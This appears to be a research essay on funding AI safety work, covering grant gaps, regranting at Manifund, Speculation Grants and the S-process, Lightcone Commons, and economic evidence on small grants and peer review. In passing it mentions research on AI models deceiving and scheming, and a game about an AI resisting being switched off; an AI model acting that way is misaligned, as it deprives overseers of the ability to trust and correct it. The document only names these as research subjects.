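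Counting unfunded researchers from a single website can also exaggerate the problem, because a project refused in one place may have been funded in another. FutureSearch found that the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis, whose grantmaking.ai listing showed no money awarded, had already raised about $52,000 through Manifund.

Evidence that small sums make a large difference comes mostly from the people who gave them. Manifund counts Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, among its successes. Grantmakers with budgets from Manifund gave Apollo $335,000 in late 2023, and it has since grown from eight people to about forty. But larger funders had already given it $2 million, as Manifund points out, so Apollo might have grown just as much without the smaller grants.

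### Five groups and $10 million each

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged Muehlhauser in May 2026 in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. As a quick proof of concept, he listed Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. The first three study or test what AI models can do, MATS trains researchers and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI.

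He then said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is harder than it looks, the fund may be doing harm and ought to stop.

Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient was happy to fund many of the same groups generously. He knew unfavourable facts about some of the others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. He added that the fund mostly answers applications, while his own team increasingly designs projects itself. Alexander's information might also be out of date if a group had just won a large grant. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

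Muehlhauser gives four general reasons why a good group might still want money. They are easier to judge by asking whether the group would accept Coefficient's money today, and whether Coefficient would offer it after looking at the group properly. There is a funding gap only if both answers are yes.

| Why the group still wants money | Would it accept Coefficient's money? | Would Coefficient offer it after a proper look? |
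|---|---|---|
| It wants to depend less on Coefficient | Perhaps not | Often yes |
| It falls below Coefficient's bar | Yes | No |
| Coefficient funded it recently and has not looked again | Yes | Unknown |
| It is waiting for a review | Yes | Unknown |

A group that prefers other donors usually has a choice, so its wish for variety is not a funding gap. The exception is a group whose work would suffer if it took the money, such as a European policy institute that could no longer present itself as free of American influence. The last two rows could contain a gap, but nobody can tell until someone examines the groups. A reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, which would at least help the fund find those still waiting.

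Even if Alexander was right about all five, $50 million is only 5 per cent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's calculation for 2025, four of his groups would have shared about $2.3 million of the extra $15 million, and the fifth, Apollo, was not listed. That is far below his figure, although the $15 million would also have been divided among 51 other applications. We can't learn much about individuals from the exchange, because all five are organisations that large funders already know.

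### Who faces a higher bar?

Better evidence of a gap comes from an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, who estimated in early 2025 that groups Good Ventures would not support, or would not support fully, had access to only about a quarter of the field's charitable money and had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar to get funded. If the requirement is twice as high, a project from one of these groups that does 1.8 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' weakest grant still gets nothing.

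Whether that is a gap depends on why Good Ventures held back. Its advisers had judged the quality of most agent foundations research, which uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would behave, to be below their bar, though they may have been wrong. Other obstacles had nothing to do with quality. Many policy institutes outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American donor, and the evaluator thought that technical research was underfunded partly because Coefficient had trouble hiring people to assess it.

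The evaluator expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and for larger organisations much of that has happened. Manifund reports that Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project and new money that brought the total to £27 million. The evaluators for Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent theorists from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so people who understand theoretical work are now judging it.

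Some national gaps are harder to close because both the group and the donor face restrictions. AIGS Canada, which briefs Canadian parliamentarians on the dangers of superintelligence, needed money urgently but did not want foreign money, which might have made its advice look suspect. It was also not a registered charity, so donors who had already put their year's giving into an account reserved for charities could not easily help. Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, so it does little for a researcher in Jakarta or Warsaw whom its staff have never met.

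Newcomers to the field have more options than they used to. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that many people now working on existential risk owe much of their start to the Long-Term Future Fund. It says that other groups, such as BlueDot, now help people enter the field too.

A larger second grant looks harder to get. Someone who has spent a $5,000 grant well and now wants a year's salary needs too much for a BlueDot Rapid Grant and too little for Coefficient's call for founders, which starts at $200,000. Manifund, BlueDot's career grants and the Transformative AI Fund all cover amounts in between. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. A good second project therefore has a fair chance of funding, but most of these funding sources are small or new, and their records are too short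 to show how many such projects they miss.

### Is money really what is missing?

A reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that the field now had plenty of money but few strong applicants. If so, extra grantmakers would only study the same few applicants more closely. The reader added that almost everyone in any organisation believes their team needs more staff, so grantmakers' complaints about being understaffed are weak evidence.

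The largest funder's experience partly supports this. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But he also wrote that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few that were excellent and ready. In 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues wanted to fund dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, but had not received good applications from potential founders for many of them. Muehlhauser thinks grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking, which is plausible, but he gives no figures for how well this has worked.

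Supervisors are scarce as well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports that far more people apply to fellowships, courses and projects than organisations have room for. Doubling a programme's funding wouldn't quickly double the number of experienced researchers available to guide newcomers.

A lack of founders explains well why very large sums go unspent, but it poorly explains refusing $30,000 to someone who wants to carry out one study without running an organisation. A lack of supervisors may even increase the number of good small projects without funding, since people who miss out on a fellowship often can enter the field only by working alone.

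Weak applications account for many refusals. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed only about one application in six. They did not fund at least 58 of the projects they endorsed. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of these projects may have found money since. Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grantees by 1 November. When it does, anyone can check how many of the 58 are on it, which would be among the best evidence yet on whether good small projects stay unfunded.

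Some people believe that charitable research is now well funded but political work lacks money. American foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, so most of the field's money cannot reach even promising ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's calculation suggests that lobbying also lacks money. If the fund had had an extra $15 million, the Center for AI Safety would have received another $290,000 and its separate advocacy arm another $840,000.

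Advocates may face other obstacles to funding. According to Manifund, the company that runs the fund's process did not go ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended in the 2026 round. The company did not say which, but it has said that it does not want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Nobody has measured what an extra dollar achieves in either campaigns or research. If campaigns are the better use of money, donors are right to leave some decent research unfunded, and research proposals that narrowly miss funding are not evidence of a gap.

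### Comparing winners with near-winners

The best way to find out what a grant changes is to compare applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) did this for small American energy firms that applied for Department of Energy research grants. The first grant, Phase 1, was worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of work to prove that an idea could succeed.

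The grants came through competitions on narrow subjects, such as solar-powered desalination, with about ten applicants each. Officials ranked the applicants with advice from outside experts, without knowing how many awards a separate office would then decide to make. The average was 1.7. A second-place firm could therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to the firm. Howell used regression discontinuity to compare firms on either side of the cutoff, controlling for their rank.

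*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, found that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. At $150,000 a grant, each additional firm that attracted investors cost about $1.7 million. The chance of earning any revenue rose from 52 per cent to 63 per cent. Howell's 2019 analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy programmes found that winners employed about 19 per cent more people, and paid them about 11 per cent more, than they would have without a grant.

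The money helped young firms and first-time winners most. Each earlier award reduced the effect on patents by about a fifth. Winners could then apply for around $1 million in a second phase, which had much less effect per dollar on patents and no clear effect on jobs, pay or revenue. The evidence on these larger grants is weaker, because each competition had too few applicants to compare those on either side of a cutoff. Almost 40 per cent of the first-phase winners never applied for the second, and many of those already had investors, as Howell explains in her research summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

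Howell concludes that such small grants had a large effect because firms used the money to build and test prototypes, which investors could then examine. Investors had little reason to treat a grant as a seal of approval, since the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed. She reads the results as credit rationing of the kind that Stiglitz and Weiss described.

This is the best evidence that the kind of gap described here can exist among people doing research, and that small first grants can help fill it, although the evidence is about companies. A safety researcher could use a first grant to produce an early result, which a larger funder could judge more easily than a proposal. But there are no venture capitalists to take over the funding if the work goes well, so the benefit depends on whether larger funders look at what small grants produce.

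Howell's later work compared two kinds of US Air Force competition. Some sought a solution to a tightly defined need, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft, while others let firms propose anything they thought useful. Howell reports that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt the technology and investors more likely to back the firm, while winning a tightly defined one had no measurable effect on either. This was partly because the open competitions attracted younger firms with less history of defence work. AI safety funders who close their open calls and choose projects themselves may lose the same kind of applicant.

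A version of the study for AI safety would need a funder that ranks applicants before it knows how many it can afford. Researchers would also need to follow rejected applicants as carefully as funded ones for at least a year or two, and record any money the rejected applicants get elsewhere. If most of those who narrowly missed out quickly find another funder, the study will show little difference between them and the funded applicants, which would be good evidence against a gap.

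Small samples are a serious obstacle to measuring the effect of a grant. Suppose half of the unfunded applicants are still doing safety research two years later. With 33 winners and 33 near-winners, as in the grantmaking.ai round, a study could reliably detect an effect only if grants raised that share to about 80 per cent. Detecting a rise to 65 per cent would take nearly 170 people in each group, and more after allowing for rank, so several funders would have to combine their records.

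Some of the data needed to answer this question already exists. The grantmaking.ai applications are mostly public, and so are the grantees' progress updates (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). But comparing the 33 funded projects with the 58 that were endorsed but not funded would be misleading, because the reviewers presumably funded the ones they liked best. A funder could avoid that problem by choosing at random among the applicants closest to its funding cutoff. It would lose very little, since it already judges those projects to be about equally good.

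## How does judgement-based funding work?

Someone who has worked with a researcher for a year already knows most of what a grantmaker would spend days trying to find out, such as whether the researcher finishes things, drops bad ideas quickly and cares about the subject. They learned this through joint work, at no cost to the funder. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose vetting a stranger takes ten hours, checking on a former colleague takes one, and an hour costs $100. Vetting would then cost 20 per cent of a $5,000 grant for the stranger and 2 per cent for the colleague, but the difference would hardly matter on a $500,000 grant.

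A grantmaker's personal knowledge of an applicant can also partly replace collateral. The grantmaker can often see a project's weakness directly, and so doesn't need a test that only people with savings can pass. The grantee also has a reason to do the work well, because the two will probably meet again.

In judgement-based funding, a donor picks someone whose judgement they trust, and that person decides on grants without requiring collateral, credentials or a minimum score. The donor still has to assess this person, but one assessment can cover dozens of grants.

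### Why the person who knows should decide

A foundation could instead ask well-connected researchers for their opinions and let a committee decide. Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002) explains why this may not work. It examines how firms divide money among investment projects, where the best arrangement depends on the type of information involved. Anyone further up the firm can check hard information, such as a sales figure, but nobody else can verify soft information, such as one person's impression that somebody is honest.

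In Stein's model, managers have to put effort into learning about projects, and they have good reason to do so if they can act on what they find. In a large hierarchy, someone higher up decides, and that person can't tell a well-founded recommendation from special pleading and may send the money elsewhere. Managers who expect this do less research. A hierarchy therefore loses soft information both because its members can't pass it on convincingly and because they eventually stop collecting it. Hierarchies do better when managers can easily turn what they know into hard evidence.

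A grantmaker at a big foundation might have soft information about a candidate, such as that someone with no papers asked the best questions in a reading group. A colleague two levels up can't check this and might reasonably suspect the grantmaker of doing a favour for a friend, so the grantmaker will learn to propose people with good CVs. Giving the grantmaker a budget and the power to spend it would solve this problem, but would also make it harder for anyone else to catch mistakes and favouritism.

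Stein's example is bank mergers. When large banks take over small ones, lending to small businesses falls sharply, as the theory predicts if such loans depend on soft information. But large banks may also prefer bigger loans because examining each borrower has a fixed cost. Stein later linked the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge belongs to particular people in particular places and never reaches a central planner's statistics.

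Lending relationships offer more direct evidence. *The Benefits of Lending Relationships* (Petersen and Rajan, 1994) used a US government survey of small firms and found that firms with close ties to a lender could get more credit, while the effect on interest rates was smaller. Firms that borrowed from several lenders paid higher rates and could borrow less.

This fits the theory of credit rationing, since a bank that knows a borrower well can make loans it would otherwise refuse. The survey is weaker evidence of cause, since sound firms may find it easier to keep a lender, and some firms may go to several lenders because the first turned them down. Still, the Industrial and Commercial Finance Corporation opened local branches for much the same reason. If the finding about several lenders also applies to grants, researchers who seek many funders to protect their independence may be at a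 disadvantage, because each new funder has to get to know them.

### Grantmakers with other jobs

Three programmes in AI safety let individuals choose grants with someone else's money. Many of these people spend most of their time on research or running organisations. The programmes describe their terms as follows:

| | Regrantor at Manifund | Speculator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Direct grantor at Lightcone Commons |
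|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per person | $100,000 or more in 2025 | Typically $400,000, and about $500,000 on average | Whatever a funder sets |
| Fastest result | Payment within a week of the recommendation | A grant about a week after the request | Immediate payment |
| Check before payment | Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and fits its mission | The fund decides whether to follow the recommendation | The funder's own review, a staff checklist or none |
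| Result of a poor choice | A public record, and less chance of a larger budget | A smaller budget and a damaged reputation | The budget may not be refilled |

Regranting at Manifund starts with choosing the regrantors. *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists three qualities: taste, a supply of promising leads and the energy to pursue them. Manifund mostly avoids existing grantmakers, who can often get a project funded without its help, and looks for people in different places, subjects and organisations (Manifund, 2025). Its 2025 group included Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research.

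A grant usually begins with a conversation between the regrantor and the researcher. The regrantor decides whether to fund the work and writes a public explanation, and then Manifund screens the grant and sends the money. Researchers can also post a proposal on the site and hope a regrantor notices it. Because regrantors decide alone and are accountable for the quality of their choices, Manifund hopes they will take chances that a committee would avoid. Manifund wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants.

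In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker noticed that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating to ask for a desk and access to AI models for some experiments. According to Manifund, Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. An open call might well have missed this project, since Long was unsure whether to ask for help.

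Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, totalling $2 million. Half were for about $6,000 or less, far below what most foundations consider, but ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40 per cent of the total. Although regrantors are chosen for their local knowledge, they still give much of their money to groups that are well known in the field. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. Hobbhahn had meant to fund individuals who study scheming by AI models, but gave about half of the remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind Lightcone Commons.

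Regrantors' written reasons show that they also rely on other people's knowledge. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, largely because of colleagues' opinions. Thomas Larsen asked several trusted people about a team before giving it $40,000. People who trust each other can share soft information, such as opinions about a team, even if a committee of strangers would discount it.

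Manifund argues that donors should use part-time grantmakers even though full-time ones exist, because many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Its reasoning is that each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. If so, the advantage should shrink as one person's budget grows. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 would spread the money widely, giving $200,000 each to 15 people who have done well and $50,000 each to another 20.

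The Long-Term Future Fund also had part-time managers. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head explained that its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build a reputation under a new name. An organisation that depends on soft information can't easily keep that information when the people who hold it leave.

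### How a Speculation Grant is judged afterwards

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people called Speculators have budgets totalling about $20 million, funded by Jaan Tallinn. The programme began with $4 million. Early on, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) announced a budget of $200,000 in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*. Liron Shapira (2026), an evaluator in the fund's latest round, says a typical budget is closer to $250,000 than the official $400,000, so individual budgets may vary a lot.

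Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in its ordinary application form, and any Speculator may contact them and recommend a grant. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* sets no deadline for a reply. The Speculator never holds the money, and the fund does not have to follow the recommendation.

The same application then goes to the fund's next main round, where a panel of evaluators decides how much the project should get in total. If the panel recommends $120,000 and a Speculator has already arranged $50,000, the project gets another $70,000. If the panel recommends only $30,000, the project keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. In 2024 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute kept a Speculation Grant of $260,000 although the panel had recommended only $53,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

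The panel's opinion also changes the Speculator's budget. In the fund's example, a Speculator, Alice, has $200,000 and directs $50,000 to an institute, which leaves $150,000. The panel later judges the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 would be if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best first dollar. Tallinn decides the total to return to the Speculators' budgets, which in this example comes to three dollars for each dollar of measured value. Alice therefore gets $99,000 back and has $249,000. If the panel had valued the grant at only $10,000, Alice would have got $30,000 back and ended with $180,000. If Alice is on the panel, the calculation leaves out Alice's opinions.

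Speculators therefore have a reason to choose carefully, but also to predict what the panel will like. A Speculator who funds a project based on something they know but the panel can't see may lose part of their budget, unless the project produces visible results before the panel decides. The fund allows Speculators to accept that loss.

Speculators also largely decide which applications are evaluated. Manifund reports that a Speculation Grant is the only guaranteed way into a main round, though evaluators can admit other applications, and that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Many of these grants are small compared with what the applicant later receives. Of the 71 organisations on the 2024 list that had a Speculation Grant, 42 had received $20,000 or less in these grants.

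### How the S-process combines several judges

The panel uses the S-process, a method that turns several evaluators' opinions into one set of grants. The "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders use software to see what would happen if they changed their minds. Tallinn developed the S-process with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

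In the 2021 round, Tallinn drew up a list of suitable evaluators and chose among them partly at random, aiming for a mix of views and of new and returning evaluators. The evaluators read the applications, interviewed some applicants and debated the applications in several long meetings. Each evaluator entered three numbers for each applicant: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars the applicant could use before another would do no good, and how the value of each extra dollar fell between those points.

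The software then took turns for the evaluators, each time giving $1,000 from one evaluator's share to the applicant that evaluator valued most at that point. It then lowered the value assigned to giving that applicant another dollar. Evaluators could also keep money for a later round if they thought the remaining applicants were too weak.

In an invented example, an evaluator has $240,000 to allocate between two projects. The first dollar is worth 10 points at project A and 6 points at project B, and the value of another dollar at each project falls steadily to zero at $200,000. The evaluator gives the first $80,000 to A, where another dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as at B. The evaluator then funds both projects until A has $140,000 and B has $100,000. Another dollar is now worth 3 points at either project, so moving money between them would not increase the total value.

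This design gave applicants a reason to ask for more than they needed. A received $140,000 by claiming that it could use $200,000. If it had said $100,000, the value of each further dollar would have fallen twice as fast, and A would have received about $86,000. Evaluators could partly correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, and the developers planned to let them draw any falling curve.

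Funders rate the evaluators in a similar way, and these ratings determine how much money each evaluator directs. In 2021, the evaluator with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least. Shapira expected each of the dozen evaluators in 2026 to direct roughly $3 million to $4 million.

The S-process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. In 2024 the fund recommended $103,000 for a project called Eisenstat Research Directions, all of it from one group of three evaluators. The other two groups recommended nothing, so a majority vote might well have rejected the project. An evaluator who knows something about a researcher can therefore act on it without first convincing the others.

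The drawback is that one evaluator's mistake can also be enough to get a project funded. If twelve people guess the value of a project, the highest guess will usually be too high. Limited budgets help, because an evaluator who gives money to an overrated project has less left for their other favourites. The fund also allocates some money according to the average of all the evaluators' curves, about $1.7 million of $19 million in 2024 and $10.4 million of $63 million in 2026.

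Funders make the final decision. In October 2026 the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, although it had already paid an earlier Speculation Grant. The company that runs the process also asked nine outside organisations to advise on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026, without giving them a veto. Each extra check makes it less certain that an evaluator's knowledge will determine which grants are made, which may weaken the incentive to gather that knowledge, as in Stein's model.

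### Sharing the cost at Lightcone Commons

When two donors like the same project, each has a reason to wait and let the other pay. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of the S-process that is open to many donors and has a fixed rule for sharing costs. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets in the round. If one donor has $6 million and another has $3 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000.

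If one of them wants to give the project less, they share the cost up to that amount and the more enthusiastic donor pays the rest:

| How much each donor wants the project to have | Donor with $6 million pays | Donor with $3 million pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both want $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Larger donor wants $300,000, smaller wants $150,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Larger donor wants $150,000, smaller wants $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

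A donor can still save money by pretending to care less. In the second row, the smaller donor pays $50,000 less than in the first, and the project still gets its $300,000. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that people can game the system to some extent but thinks others would notice. That is plausible with a handful of donors who know each other, but less plausible with a hundred donors.

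Donors can rank projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or do both. Habryka estimates that a round takes donors two or three hours if they already trust an evaluator, about ten if they must first work out whom to trust, and about 50 if they want to choose projects personally. Habryka was trying to attract donors, so these figures may be optimistic. Delegation still saves time, because judging a few evaluators takes much less work than judging hundreds of applicants.

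At the end of a round, each donor sees the list of grants and can change it, and the others can then respond. Once all donors have approved their grants, they have two months to pay. Lightcone bars donors who miss this deadline from future rounds. No donor or evaluator can block another donor's grant, although Lightcone may refuse to process a payment itself.

Donors pay 5 per cent on top of their grants, with lower rates for very large sums. Lightcone keeps 3 per cent, and the evaluator whose advice the donor followed gets 2 per cent. If the expected $45 million in the first round were split evenly among fifteen evaluators, each would advise on $3 million and earn $60,000 at the full rate. New evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started. The commission may attract busy experts, but it rewards them for winning donors' confidence, whether or not their choices turn out well.

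Lightcone also tries to reduce the strain on evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its evaluators to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications in 2026, or at most nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent far longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. Evaluators can quickly judge people they know, but most applicants are strangers to any one evaluator.

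At Lightcone, applicants answer only four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details. Staff read each application as it arrives, rate it from one to five stars and label it by topic, so evaluators can ignore applications outside their own subjects. This saves time but can disadvantage outsiders, since an unusual project may not reach an evaluator who understands it. Evaluators can also recommend someone who never applied.

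### Paying before the round ends

Panels are slow to make decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published the results on 30 September. Lightcone planned to take two months for its first round, and hopes to move to monthly rounds with decisions in two to three weeks on average.

Direct grantors can pay sooner. Suppose a grantor gives a researcher $10,000 today and the project wins $40,000 in the next round. The first $10,000 of that award refills the grantor's budget, and the researcher gets the other $30,000. If the project wins nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget isn't refilled. Lightcone encourages donors to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses out, and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices do very well.

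The grantor takes the risk that an investor would take with an impact certificate, but the researcher doesn't give up any shares. This could help people who have no savings to live on while a panel decides. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

### Waiting for applications or recruiting a founder

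In active grantmaking, such as Coefficient Giving's strategy-driven work, the funder identifies what the field lacks before anyone has asked for money, then designs a project and looks for someone to run it. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, listed organisations that Coefficient would like to exist. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up an Initiative Committee to make grants without applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Regrantors can work this way on a smaller scale. Nanda, for example, asked Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000.

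Waiting for applications brings in ideas that no funder has thought of. But it requires every applicant to see what the field needs, turn that into a plan and carry it out. A fine engineer with no opinions about strategy may write a weak application. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff identify the need and plan the project, so the engineer only has to be good at the work. But the staff must already know suitable people, and they may find it hard to judge a project fairly when it was their own idea.

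A proposal from July 2026 would give these jobs to different people. Specialists would work out what the field needs and design projects to meet those needs. Grantmakers would then only have to decide whether a particular person could carry out a particular plan.

Two organisations already do something similar. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts proposals from people who don't intend to run the project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal and $1,000 for each idea it publishes, and helps find a leader and funding. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full time to find and define problems that no organisation has taken on.

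Assessing plans separately from the people who would carry them out could lower the cost of examining small projects. The case for a plan is mostly hard information, so one group of experts could assess it in writing and many funders could use the result. Only the assessment of the person would still depend on soft information. But Coefficient already has more plans than founders in some areas, and writing more plans would not fix that shortage.

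Manifund gives its regrantors nearly the opposite advice, to fund people instead of projects. The better approach probably depends on the work. Someone can build a shared testing tool or a scorecard for AI companies from another person's plan. An exploratory study often starts from one researcher's hunch about where to look, and a funder who assigns the question loses the benefit of it. Designing a project and recruiting for it can also take weeks, which is hard to justify for a $20,000 study unless several researchers can use the same plan.

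## How well does judgement pick research?

A funder could choose research by one person's judgement, or use a panel's average score, a points system or a lottery. Individual judgement is worth paying for only if it picks better research than the other methods, or equally good research at lower cost. Hardly anyone has compared them in AI safety. Government science agencies offer more evidence, because they have records of thousands of decisions and can count papers, citations and patents years later.

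### When one official decides

The US National Science Foundation normally asks outside scientists to review proposals. From 1990 to 2006, it also let its programme officers approve small grants of up to $200,000 without outside review. Applicants sent a few pages. Officers made nearly 5,000 of these grants, worth about $284 million in total. The average was roughly $57,000, close to the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

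Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes*, surveyed grant recipients and officers, interviewed experts and counted citations. They judged that about one grant in ten contributed to research that changed its field. About two-thirds of recipients had used their results to apply for larger grants from the foundation, and four in five of those who had heard back succeeded. Officers could have spent up to 5 per cent of their budgets on these grants, but an earlier review found that they spent only 0.6 per cent.

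This is encouraging evidence about one person's discretion, but it has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same money would have achieved under ordinary review. Recipients also have a reason to describe their own grants as important.

At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, outside reviewers score each proposal, but a programme director can choose a lower-scoring proposal over a higher-scoring one. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to study these choices. Directors often departed from the ranking and tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. Projects that directors had moved up the list did about as well as the others on early measures such as papers and patents.

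The directors' discretion did no visible harm, and it let the agency fund more uncertain ideas. But the records can't show what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Directors work closely with projects after choosing them, so some of the success may come from their help rather than their choices. They also had several expert reviews when they decided, which a regrantor with a $100,000 budget usually doesn't have.

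### How well panels predict success

The best evidence in favour of panels comes from *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which studied more than 130,000 medical research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008. Grants that panels scored one standard deviation worse produced 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer papers, even after the study adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. The panels therefore noticed something about the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

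Li and Agha could study only grants that won funding. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed their data, looking only at proposals that had scored in the best 20 per cent. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which projects would be most productive. This matters because a funder that can afford only one proposal in five or ten has to make its hardest choices among good proposals.

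Reviewers also disagree a great deal. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than scores for two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment left out the weak proposals that reviewers would probably have agreed on.

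A panel can apparently tell good proposals from poor ones but has trouble ranking the good ones. Similarly, Howell found that officials' rankings of small energy firms did not predict which would succeed. If panels struggle to rank good proposals, one competent person may do nearly as well at a fraction of the cost, even without a special gift for spotting talent.

### Longer grants and faster decisions

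Two other well-known pieces of evidence are less relevant to who should choose what to fund than people sometimes suggest. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first renewal if early work has failed. The paper compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but depended on shorter government grants for specific projects.

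The institute's biologists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent as the comparison suggested they would have otherwise. They also produced more papers that flopped. But expert panels choose the institute's scientists, so the study is evidence for patient funding and not for letting one person choose. The study's main weakness is that the institute looks for people who are about to do outstanding work, and using past records can't fully correct for that. Another weakness is that the institute also gives its scientists more money.

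The finding still raises a concern about small grants in AI safety, because a researcher with six months' pay has little room to fail and must start looking for the next grant well before the first one ends.

Fast Grants, which began in April 2020, paid for urgent research on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour, and about 20 expert reviewers helped the organisers decide, at first within 48 hours. The programme gave over $50 million to more than 260 projects. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), its organisers, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, reported that 64 per cent of recipients who answered a survey said the work would not have happened without the grant.

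That is good evidence that quick decisions can reach scientists whom ordinary funders are too slow to help, but weak evidence about the quality of the decisions, because the organisers were reporting on their own programme and did not follow rejected applicants. Many recipients also worked at leading universities, which had already vetted them, so a funder that decides within 48 hours on someone with no employer or publications takes a bigger risk.

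### What AI safety funders know about their results

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, compared what early recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants had produced with what the fund seemed to have hoped for. The review, *2018–2019 Long Term Future Fund Grantees: How Did They Do?*, left out some grants because of conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
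| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

Of the 17 grants that Sempere could assess, 11 met or exceeded expectations, which is a respectable record for speculative grants, many of them to individuals. But this is one person's impression of a small number of grants, made when the fund and the field were much smaller. The quarter of grants with too little information to assess may also include many failures.

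Most later checks have covered a single grant each. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post, examined $100,000 that an effective altruism fund gave the company Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was for making and marketing a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. The grant's main evaluator replied that the developer did not seem to have done very much with the money, and added, "I probably wouldn't make the grant today." The evaluator also pointed out that the outcomes of such projects vary enormously, and that in mid-2022, before FTX collapsed, money was abundant and good projects were hard to find.

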